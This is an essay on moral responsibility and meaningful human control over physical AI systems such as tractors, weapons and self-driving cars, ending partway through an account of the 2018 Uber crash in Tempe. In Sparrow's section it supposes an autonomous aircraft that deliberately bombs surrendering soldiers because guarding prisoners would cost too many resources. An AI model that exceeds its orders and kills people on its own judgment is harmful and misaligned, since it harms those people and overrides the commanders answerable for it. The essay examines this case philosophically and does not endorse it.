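# Whether people can keep moral authority over AI systems that act in the physical world

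## What it means to keep moral authority over a machine that acts

Embodied AI, which many companies call "physical AI", is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a car, a drone, an aircraft or a hospital robot that lifts patients. Its work involves moral choices: how close to pass a cyclist, whether a figure on a screen is a soldier, how firmly to urge a patient who refuses medicine. Drivers, soldiers and nurses used to make these choices on the spot. When a machine does the work, the choice may lie with an engineer who wrote a rule years earlier or an operator who had two seconds to object. The question is whether people can give machines this work and still keep authority over what counts as right.

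The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes AI, which is software, from robots, which are machines with sensors and "actuators", parts such as a gripper or a turning wheel that exert force on the world. A self-driving car is therefore a robot, and very few robots look like people. Many robots contain no AI. A typical factory arm, for example, repeats a fixed script with hardly any sensing. The difficulty arises where the two overlap, when software that interprets its surroundings also controls something heavy.

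A machine that moves can injure people when it makes a mistake. Park Hyung-bin, a professor of ethics education in Seoul, opened a 2026 series of columns on physical AI by contrasting it with chatbots and recommendation systems. Park writes that hate speech and false information damage public trust but do not directly move or touch anyone's body. A collision is also harder to undo than a false sentence, which a publisher can correct and a reader can disbelieve. People also have less time to step in. They can spend an afternoon reviewing a chatbot's draft letter, but may have only a few seconds to intervene when supervising a moving vehicle.

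The contrast between machines that act physically and pure software is one of degree. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) write that the abuse of personal data can affect a life as much as transport accidents and military operations can. Some harms done by pure software are also permanent.

### Four things a person can hand over

People can hand over at least four separate things when they give a decision to a machine. The first is the task, meaning the physical work. The second is the choice within the task, such as whether to stop for an obstacle or go round it. The third is the final say, meaning the power to overrule that choice before it takes effect. The fourth is answerability, the duty to explain and justify what happened and to accept the consequences.

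Suppose a farmer mows hay with an autonomous tractor in early summer, when deer leave their fawns lying still in the tall grass. On its most basic setting, the tractor just holds a straight line while the farmer sits in the cab and watches the crop, so she has handed over only part of the task.

Now she climbs down and sets the tractor to drive alone. It stops whenever its cameras detect an obstacle, sends a picture to her phone, and moves again only when she taps a button. She has handed over the whole task but still decides what happens to every animal the cameras detect. But an engineer at the manufacturer set how strong the signal must be before the tractor stops, because a tractor that stopped for every molehill would never finish a field. If a fawn's signal falls below that threshold, no picture reaches her phone. The engineer, whom she has never met, has made part of the choice for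 her, and quite possibly neither of them has noticed.

In a more independent setting, the software chooses whether to stop, swerve or carry on, while the farmer watches a video feed and can press a stop button. She has handed over the task and the choice but kept the final say, which matters only if she has time to use it. At 12 kilometres an hour, the tractor covers about 3.3 metres every second. If the fawn becomes visible ten metres ahead, she has three seconds, minus the tractor's braking time, to notice it, understand what it is and press the button. If she is watching four tractors at once, her final say is only nominal.

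Finally, she can send the tractor out at night and go to bed. She then gives up the task, the choice and the final say over each animal. She still decides beforehand whether this machine should mow this field this week, and she can walk the grass at dusk and carry the fawns out, or wait until they are old enough to run. So her authority comes earlier and is coarser, because she can decide about the whole night's mowing but not about any one fawn.

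Whichever of these settings the farmer uses, she still has a duty to answer for what the mower does. If it kills a neighbour's dog, the neighbour will hold her responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a remark from the American admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony, that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. The law is similar for now. Park notes that an AI system cannot bear criminal liability, so liability falls on people or companies, and that the usual tests include defects in design, careless supervision, deliberate misuse and whether someone could have foreseen the harm. The farmer may well share the blame. A missing software update would suggest that the manufacturer was at fault, while a warning against night mowing that she ignored would suggest that she was. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for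 certain harms, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

Moral sovereignty loosely means keeping both final authority over what counts as right in a decision and the duty to answer for it. It is not an established technical term, and writers on AI tend to use similar phrases. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece in *Time*, warns that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines, a much broader concern than control of one tractor. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, come closest to the sense used here when they write that humans should retain "ultimate authority over ethical judgment and accountability". Park uses "final control" in a later column on killer robots and drones, ZDNet Korea's *[피지컬AI와 윤리] 킬러 로봇과 드론의 최종 통제권*, and insists that it means more than pressing the button. For Park, the person must feel the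 weight of the killing, judge it and answer for it to the end. This demanding standard excludes much of what passes for human approval.

### Agents and loops

Whether the tractor, as well as the farmer, could hold moral authority depends on what one means by an agent. In a thin sense, common in engineering, an agent is anything that does something, so the tractor qualifies. A moral agent in the full sense can understand moral reasons, act on them and be fairly praised or blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional notion involves knowledge of the world, the ability to act in it, the ability to act on reasons (including preferences one has reflected on), and a capacity for suffering or joy.

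The philosopher James Moor, according to the same entry, drew finer distinctions. An implicit ethical agent has good behaviour built in, like a safe autopilot. An explicit one calculates an ethical quantity, such as estimated utility. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and can reasonably justify them, as an average adult can. A tractor that brakes for anything warm is an implicit agent, and one that weighs the fawn against the price of hay would be an explicit one. Neither is a full ethical agent, because neither could give the neighbour its own justification.

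If the machine is not a moral agent, people's role in its actions matters a great deal. The usual terms for that role come from debates about weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each act. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, no person takes part at the time. The farmer with the phone is in the loop, the farmer with the video feed is on it, and the sleeping farmer is out of it.

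Liu and Xu propose that human control should increase with risk. Software may handle routine matters such as data entry alone and make proposals under supervision where the risk is moderate, but a human must make the final decision in high-risk work such as surgery or the use of autonomous weapons. The scheme makes sense for a hospital that can sort its procedures by risk beforehand. It fits the hayfield less well, because running the mower over something in the grass is routine if it is a molehill and grave if it is a child, and the machine has to identify the object before anyone knows which risk level applies.

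A deeper problem with the loop is that it describes a person's position without describing what the person can do there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, point out that someone in the loop may be able to influence part of a system but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. The person may also misjudge what the machine can do, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this danger worse.

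### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of this dissatisfaction. Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36 and say it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger, and still be unable to go, so their behaviour does not respond to those reasons. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin still own the process, because they know they have chosen a random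 procedure, and they cannot blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process by which people act, so both demands apply to the person and the machine together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if things were different. A tractor that tracks would detect a fawn if one were in the grass, and would not detect one if there were none. If the people concerned had reason to act differently, the tractor's behaviour would change to match. A system can score well in testing without tracking. One classifier sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves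 and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking only has to meet a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the purpose.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was responsible when choosing to drink.

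A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the fawn detector is excellent and stops the tractor for deer, dogs and children in any weather. Its engineers know its abilities thoroughly but consider whatever happens in the field the farmer's responsibility. The farmer accepts that she would have to answer for an accident, but she has had no training and doesn't know what the detector can miss. The tractor satisfies tracking but fails tracing, because no one person both understands the detector and accepts being answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it while overrating the weapon. Tracing fails in these cases even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because no one is in a position to see trouble coming. Both writers stress that tracing is meant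 to prevent harm as much as to find someone to blame.

In the reverse case, the farmer has taken a course and knows that the detector learned from photographs of standing adult deer, so it misses anything lying flat. She wants the fawns spared and knows the neighbours will blame her if they die. But rain is coming and will spoil the hay, so she starts the mower. The tracing condition is met, because she understood the machine's limits and must answer for what it does. But the tracking condition fails, because the machine does not respond to her own reason for sparing the fawns.

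If she cares only about the hay, though, the tractor responds perfectly to her reasons. Whether tracking holds then depends on whether the relevant reasons are hers, the neighbours', or those of the legislators who wrote the animal welfare law. The definition requires only that the reasons be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these can be bad reasons. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is plainly guilty for that reason. On their view, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. This is a fair answer as far as guilt goes, but two people can accept the whole theory and still disagree about a particular tractor because they disagree about whose values it should serve.

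The theory still has practical uses, because it directs attention away from the button and towards things that a designer or a government can change. A car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may remain under control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane, just as a poor fawn detector does less harm in a field that someone has cleared the evening before. Training and licensing can repair a failure of tracing. The standard also varies with the setting. Under the theory, a robot in health care should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

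### What to ask of each case

Four questions follow for any machine that acts on people's lives or bodies: who set its values, who could step in, how much time they had, and who answered for what happened afterwards. With the tractor, the engineer who fixed the threshold set values as well as the farmer who picked the mode. A stop button means little unless we know how many seconds someone had to press it. The last question is about what courts, companies and victims actually did, which may differ from what a theory of responsibility would recommend.

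The theory of meaningful human control does not settle whether the human final say improved the outcome, because its two conditions, tracking and tracing, concern who is in control and who is responsible. Settling that requires comparing results with and without the person. The farmer who can stop the tractor for a fawn can also mistake the fawn for a stone in a blurred picture on her phone and let the mower continue. A farm could meet both conditions and still lose more fawns than the farm next door, where the software runs alone.

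## The argument that responsibility cannot pass to a machine

Suppose the farm next door, where the software mows alone, does lose fewer fawns. Many philosophers would still refuse to leave a graver choice to such a machine, however low its error rate. Their reason is an argument about responsibility, which runs in three steps:

1. Only a moral agent can be responsible for an action.
2. No present AI system is a moral agent.
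3. So no present AI system can take over responsibility from the people who build or use it.

The argument concludes only that a machine cannot receive responsibility. It leaves open whether a person who hands work over to a machine remains responsible for it or whether no one is responsible.

Writers who accept the three steps draw different conclusions. Some conclude that responsibility never moves, and a person always has it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares today's systems with legendary artificial beings such as the Golem, places responsibility on people and institutions. This conclusion needs a further premise, that whenever a machine does harm, at least one person meets the conditions for being responsible. The usual conditions are control over what happened and knowledge of what was at stake. In some accidents nobody meets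 them, even without AI. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to travel, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society bears the cost.

Others conclude that people must not hand over certain decisions at all. Sparrow (2007) drew this conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer robots*. This conclusion depends on the premise that it is wrong to cause some outcomes, such as deaths in war, by a means that typically leaves nobody responsible. Without that premise, a death for which nobody is responsible is a misfortune, like a death by lightning, and gives no reason to forbid the machine.

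Still others conclude that institutions must appoint someone to answer for what a machine does. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, propose three rules for public offices that adopt AI, the first of which is to keep clear and just human lines of accountability. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks" and blame them on choices in the design of the technology and the institution. Their conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that a role can make people fairly answerable for acts they neither chose nor foresaw. A company could appoint its most junior employee to answer for everything its robots do, but few people would think the appointment alone made that employee fairly answerable.

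The conclusions also conflict. If a person always remains responsible, Sparrow loses this reason for keeping autonomous weapons out of war, and institutions need to identify the responsible person rather than appoint one.

### Why a machine is not a moral agent

Whether any AI system is a moral agent depends partly on the definition. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes a range of definitions. On the weakest, a moral agent is anything that can conform to moral requirements, even if only from fear of punishment. On the strongest, which goes back to Kant, a moral agent must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. A tractor that reliably stops for fawns could arguably meet the weakest definition, but that would not let the farmer pass responsibility to it, because something can conform to a rule without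 deserving blame when it breaks the rule. The argument therefore needs the full sense of "moral agent", which already includes being open to fair praise or blame. The claim that only moral agents can be responsible is then close to a truism, and the dispute is about whether a machine could be a moral agent.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes the standard view that a moral agent needs consciousness to grasp moral requirements and to deliberate rationally. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts with a purpose, but we don't blame it because it is not subject to the rule against stealing.

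In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow compares three people who take advice. Brian uses an app to work out his mortgage repayments. Charles lets a garage diagnose his car. Adam's father is in a coma. If Adam stops the treatment, his father's organs could save three other people, and if he continues it, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, but in Sparrow's view Adam has hardly thought at all, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision, not the app's.

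Sparrow takes his explanation from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Moral advice also depends on who gives it. We listen to people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake, and we discount the same words from a glib speaker. A machine has no life that could give its advice this authority, and it makes no sense to imagine it ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness. Sparrow infers that only the designers and users are doing ethics, and that one or both become responsible for whatever the machine does in a situation they could not anticipate.

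Adam's case is persuasive about machines that give advice, but it proves less about machines that act. The app did harm by letting Adam avoid thinking, and nobody avoids that kind of thinking when a car brakes for a child. Sparrow also accepts that machines can make choices with better or worse consequences. His argument is only about who has to live with the choice, so it gives no reason to expect bad results from machines.

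The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they lack feeling. She treats them as a moral counterpart to the philosophers' "zombie", an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. In her view, something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it. Even if an algorithm stores a list of values with a number beside each, it cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

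Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) apply a similar thought to weapons. They imagine a soldier who joins a just war out of hatred for an ethnic group and then kills only people he may lawfully kill. Something is still wrong with his killing, because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine cannot act for the right reasons either, so its killing has a comparable defect, though other considerations might outweigh it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument along with Sparrow's and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One natural reply is that an artillery shell acts for no reasons and we judge the gunner's reasons instead, but this reply weakens as the weapon determines more of what happens after launch.

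### The case for artificial moral agents

Some philosophers deny that moral agency needs a mind. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that a system counts as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without constant direction and changes its behaviour with experience. On their account, such a system can be an artificial moral agent even if it has no mind. Ordinary opinion partly supports this view. Arvan cites research in which people called the actions of simple AI wrongful but blamed only AI that could understand what others think and feel.

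Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, discuss experiments in which people rated a language model's answers to moral questions as more virtuous than human answers. They object that a system can produce a kind sentence without caring about anyone. They also warn that people who credit a robot with a human-like mind tend to blame it when joint work fails, and then overlook the designers, testers and regulators behind it.

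Christian List raises a harder challenge by comparing AI systems to organisations. We hold companies responsible even though they have no face, feelings or capacity for remorse, the same things Sparrow and Véliz say machines lack. Schmitz and Bryson make an argument that can be used to answer him. They argue that accountability needs someone who responds to penalties, and that officials respond because they dread prison, value their rank and have families to support. A fine works on a company in the same way, because its managers and shareholders mind losing the money. A robot has no such people inside it, and if its owner bears the fine, the owner is the one being held accountable.

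Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium that steers towards food to stay alive, because people set its objectives. They liken its "values" to those of a person raised under severe oppression, who never had the chance to examine them. They do not rule out future machines that have a limited moral agency without being conscious. Part of their evidence is already out of date. They describe language models as reacting mechanically to prompts, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe agents that break goals into parts, use tools and act for long periods with little supervision. Formosa and colleagues' point that people set the objectives still applies to these agents.

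If someone did build such a machine, the claim that no AI is a moral agent would be false, and responsibility could in principle pass to it. But Arvan argues that a machine with a human-like moral psychology would plausibly be conscious and have a will of its own, and so would be entitled to rights and freedoms like ours. The farmer could blame such a tractor for killing a fawn, but she would also have to consider whether it was willing to mow.

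### How a harm can belong to nobody

If a machine cannot be responsible for a harm, the obvious candidates are its maker and its user. Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harms for which neither is responsible. With an ordinary device, the operating manual determines which of them is responsible. It lists what the device will do, so an operator who relies on it has control and accepts the consequences. If the device does something else, the maker is responsible. Matthias applies this even to a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

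No manual can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but still be unable to predict any single wait. In a more troubling example, an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy, learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

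These examples reflect a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct the program, but someone who trains a neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as a large grid of numbers, can only test it from outside. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes in order to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a growing responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machines do.

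He also considers having a human expert check each result, but rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because people want the program where no expert is available. He finds a statistical guarantee insufficient too, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not establish who is responsible for the others.

The robot dog is weaker evidence than it first appears, because although Sony could not have foreseen the gallop, it could have foreseen that a robot free to experiment with its gait in a family flat might knock over a child. A kind of harm is much easier to foresee than a particular instance of it, and a good deal of the later dispute is about which of the two someone must be able to foresee to be responsible. Matthias's strongest cases also involve machines that keep learning in use. A car whose software changes only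 when its maker releases an update is not such a machine, though it can still surprise its maker.

In Sparrow's wartime version of the problem, an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try for the machine's act.

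The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If the system also learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as an officer does by ordering artillery fire. But artillery is merely inaccurate, while this weapon selects its own targets, and the more it chooses for itself, the less the officer's orders determine the result. The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but Sparrow finds it hard to see what punishing a machine would amount to.

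Sparrow thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone can be held responsible for the decision to kill him, and that otherwise we treat him like vermin. The enemy's relatives, too, are entitled to know who was responsible and why he was killed. Sparrow concedes that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible. He doubts that human approval will solve the problem for long, since combat is getting faster and enemies can attack the communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that labels aircraft as friend or foe.

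Sparrow's argument is conditional, because he leaves open whether any weapon is, or will be, autonomous in the sense he describes. This helps explain how he could later write that designers or users are responsible for whatever machines do. If a weapon has ends of its own, the people around it may escape blame, but if machines cannot do ethics at all, those people remain responsible. A responsibility gap therefore arises only if a weapon is independent enough to excuse the officer but not independent enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow expects future systems to fall in this grey area. A critic can reply that the independence that excuses the officer would also make the weapon blameworthy, so no weapon could fall in between.

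### Four different things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only a gap in blame, and that people can lose at least three other kinds of responsibility.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Fair blame for wrongdoing | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
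| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their acts to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the will to fulfil it | Engineers who look only at technical benefits |

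AI is only one cause of gaps in responsibility. A modern car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency, a road authority and a licensing office, and each party may have an honest excuse after a crash. Large bureaucracies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning. If people can count on an excuse, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are equally critical of those who expect more explainable software or new liability rules to solve everything. Their remedy is meaningful human control, with its conditions of tracking and tracing.

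Their list makes it easier to see what each remedy repairs. An insurance fund can pay the injured child's family even if no one was at fault, but it gives them no explanation. A full technical report from the manufacturer would explain a great deal and might show that nobody deserves blame.

### Critics who see no gap, or no harm in one

The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders do not control whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects that assumption and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm similarly argues that we already hold people responsible for others whom they supervise and direct without controlling their every movement. This reasoning works well for an officer who knows roughly what a weapon tends to do, but less well for a car owner whose manufacturer changed the car's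 software overnight.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) set a stricter test for a responsibility gap. It must seem fitting to hold someone accountable for the harm, and our ordinary ways of assigning accountability must provide no suitable person. They doubt that new technology often creates such gaps, because those practices already cope with negligence, recklessness and shared projects. They accept that machines are not responsible but reject the further claim that existing practices are inadequate.

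Daniel Tigard's objection is more radical, because he rejects the idea that somebody ought to be responsible. As Danaher (2022) summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either we can trace the harm to a human being, in which case there is no gap, or we cannot, in which case nobody is a fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. This argument concerns the situation after the harm. Sparrow objects to an earlier choice, when an army could have used a weapon that leaves someone answerable and picked one that does not. Telling the relatives afterwards that their demand has no proper target does not excuse that choice.

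Peter Königs (2022) asks those who fear responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. He argues that neither their consequences nor the rules of just war make them as worrying as Matthias and Sparrow suppose. The argument about consequences depends partly on evidence. If companies took just as much care without the threat of blame, an important reason for concern would disappear. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* disagrees, finding that attempts to explain the gap away fail in medicine. Many people contribute causally to a diagnosis, and being one of the causes is not enough to make a person morally responsible.

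Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. Some choices are tragic because two obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and either choice leaves a moral stain. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice. People can deny the tragedy, bear the burden themselves or delegate the decision, but delegating to other people only passes the distress to them. Danaher's example is the workers who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook so that the rest of us do not see them. Present machines feel no distress, so handing them a tragic choice can reduce the total burden, but only if we do not then trace the blame back to a person.

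The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate keep all their responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose that method. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is not. For example, two farmers who dispute a field may do best to let an arbitrator divide it, and the purpose of arbitration is to separate their decision from his. This comparison makes delegating to machines look slightly better than it is, because the farmers can ask an arbitrator for reasons and a court can remove him for bias.

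Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and really weigh the competing values. These limits exclude most of the physical harm that machines do, such as when a mower kills a fawn because it misclassified the animal as a molehill, since no tragic choice is involved. Danaher also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the habit of moral judgment.

### Answering without being at fault

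Another group accepts that machines cannot be responsible and that nobody may have foreseen the harm, but denies that responsibility always requires foresight or fault. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

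Kiener turns this into a general rule. People are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. He explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who promised a trip to the beach and could not go should take the children tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver cannot undo the death, so the next best thing is to answer for it. This differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or be punished however careful they were. Kiener's driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took proper care.

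In the same case with software driving the lorry, engineers wrote the algorithms, testers simulated rare situations, compliance officers checked the standards, designers decided which alerts the user would see, and the user sent the lorry out. If each helped to cause the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents, each is answerable. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is managing it.

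Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, extended this in September 2026 to AI agents that act many times an hour. In their example, a research leader's email agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not see the message and could not have approved every one. But she wrote the agent's instructions, and her role obliged her to protect confidential work, so she must answer for the mistake. She may be able to show that nothing was wrong with her instructions, or that she could not reasonably have spotted what was missing. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. If the software did not follow adequate instructions, its provider must answer for that. Both can be fully answerable at once, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

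David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had that opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The same distinction arose in the robot dog case, where Sony could have limited the dog's speed even though it could not have guarded against that particular gallop.

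Their account explains how a role can make a person answerable, a premise missing from the demand that institutions appoint someone to answer. It also requires that the person appointed have had a real chance to shape what the machine does. This rules out the junior employee and anyone who sits beside the machine merely to absorb the blame, a position known as a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should not yet deploy a system that nobody can properly oversee. They admit that instructions, logs and inspection reports can make people appear to have control when they have none.

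Answerability does not meet all of Sparrow's demands. The officer who sent the aircraft could tell the dead soldiers' relatives why she used it and what precautions she took, but she might be unable to tell them why it bombed men who were surrendering. Having many answerable people does not guarantee an answer either, since an engineer, a tester and an operator can each refer the relatives to the next person.

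### Duties that the law already keeps in place

Courts have long dealt with people who delegate work and then deny responsibility for the result. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Californian driver hit another car when her brakes failed. She had paid a garage to overhaul the brakes three months earlier and had no reason to suspect a fault. The state's supreme court held that the duty to keep a car's brakes in order is non-delegable, so she was liable for the mechanic's carelessness. In the *Woodland* case (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a severe brain injury during a swimming lesson that her education authority had contracted out. The UK Supreme Court held that the authority had a duty to ensure that whoever it used took care of the pupils.

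A non-delegable duty in this sense lets people hand over a task but not the liability for it. The driver was free to use a garage, and the school was free to hire swimming teachers. The mechanic and the teachers were full moral agents, so the rule cannot depend on any defect in the person who receives the work. Judges based it on the danger of the activity, or on the fact that people such as pupils and patients depend on whoever has charge of them. If those reasons are good, they apply to a driver who relies on software, whether or not software could ever be a moral agent.

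Both rulings, however, assume that someone was careless. The education authority would be liable for a negligent lifeguard, but not for an accident that no lifeguard could have prevented. When a learning machine causes harm, there may be no careless person for the owner to answer for. To close that gap, a court would have to judge the machine's conduct by the standard it applies to a human driver, or impose liability without a finding of carelessness. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) adds that the law can go wrong by holding the wrong person liable, such as the nearest operator, or by letting several parties avoid liability by blaming one another.

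Some acts of government fall under a stricter rule that forbids handing over the decision itself. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider personally whether to detain him without trial, and a junior minister had signed the order instead. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a "non-delegable core" of state decisions on similar grounds. They argue that governing includes being accountable, so a decision that exercises state authority needs a person who answers for it. They do not claim that AI would decide badly, and they leave open how capable it may become.

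The judges in the Adams case gave weight to the seriousness of detention without trial, and saw no sign that considering each order would overburden the minister. The second reason is hard to apply to a vehicle or a mower, which makes more decisions in an hour than a minister could review in a year.

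## Drivers who were supposed to watch the car

Nobody could approve a car's choices one by one, so manufacturers that wanted to keep a person in charge put one on the loop, supervising from the driver's seat. In most cars with automated steering on sale today, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must supervise it constantly and remains legally responsible. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Companies testing higher levels of automation on public roads have also paid people to sit behind the wheel and watch.

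In two American crashes, one with a test car and one with a Level 2 car, the person at the wheel had looked away because of a phone. The test car's operator pleaded guilty to a crime, while the company that built the software was not charged. In the Level 2 case, a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo SUV fitted with experimental driving software on a fixed route through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, was in the driver's seat as the car's operator. On its second lap, the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across the road between crosswalks. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

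The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second, when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement | Other events |
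|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | She is about 107 metres ahead; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve, 74 metres away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
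| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second pause on braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
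| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

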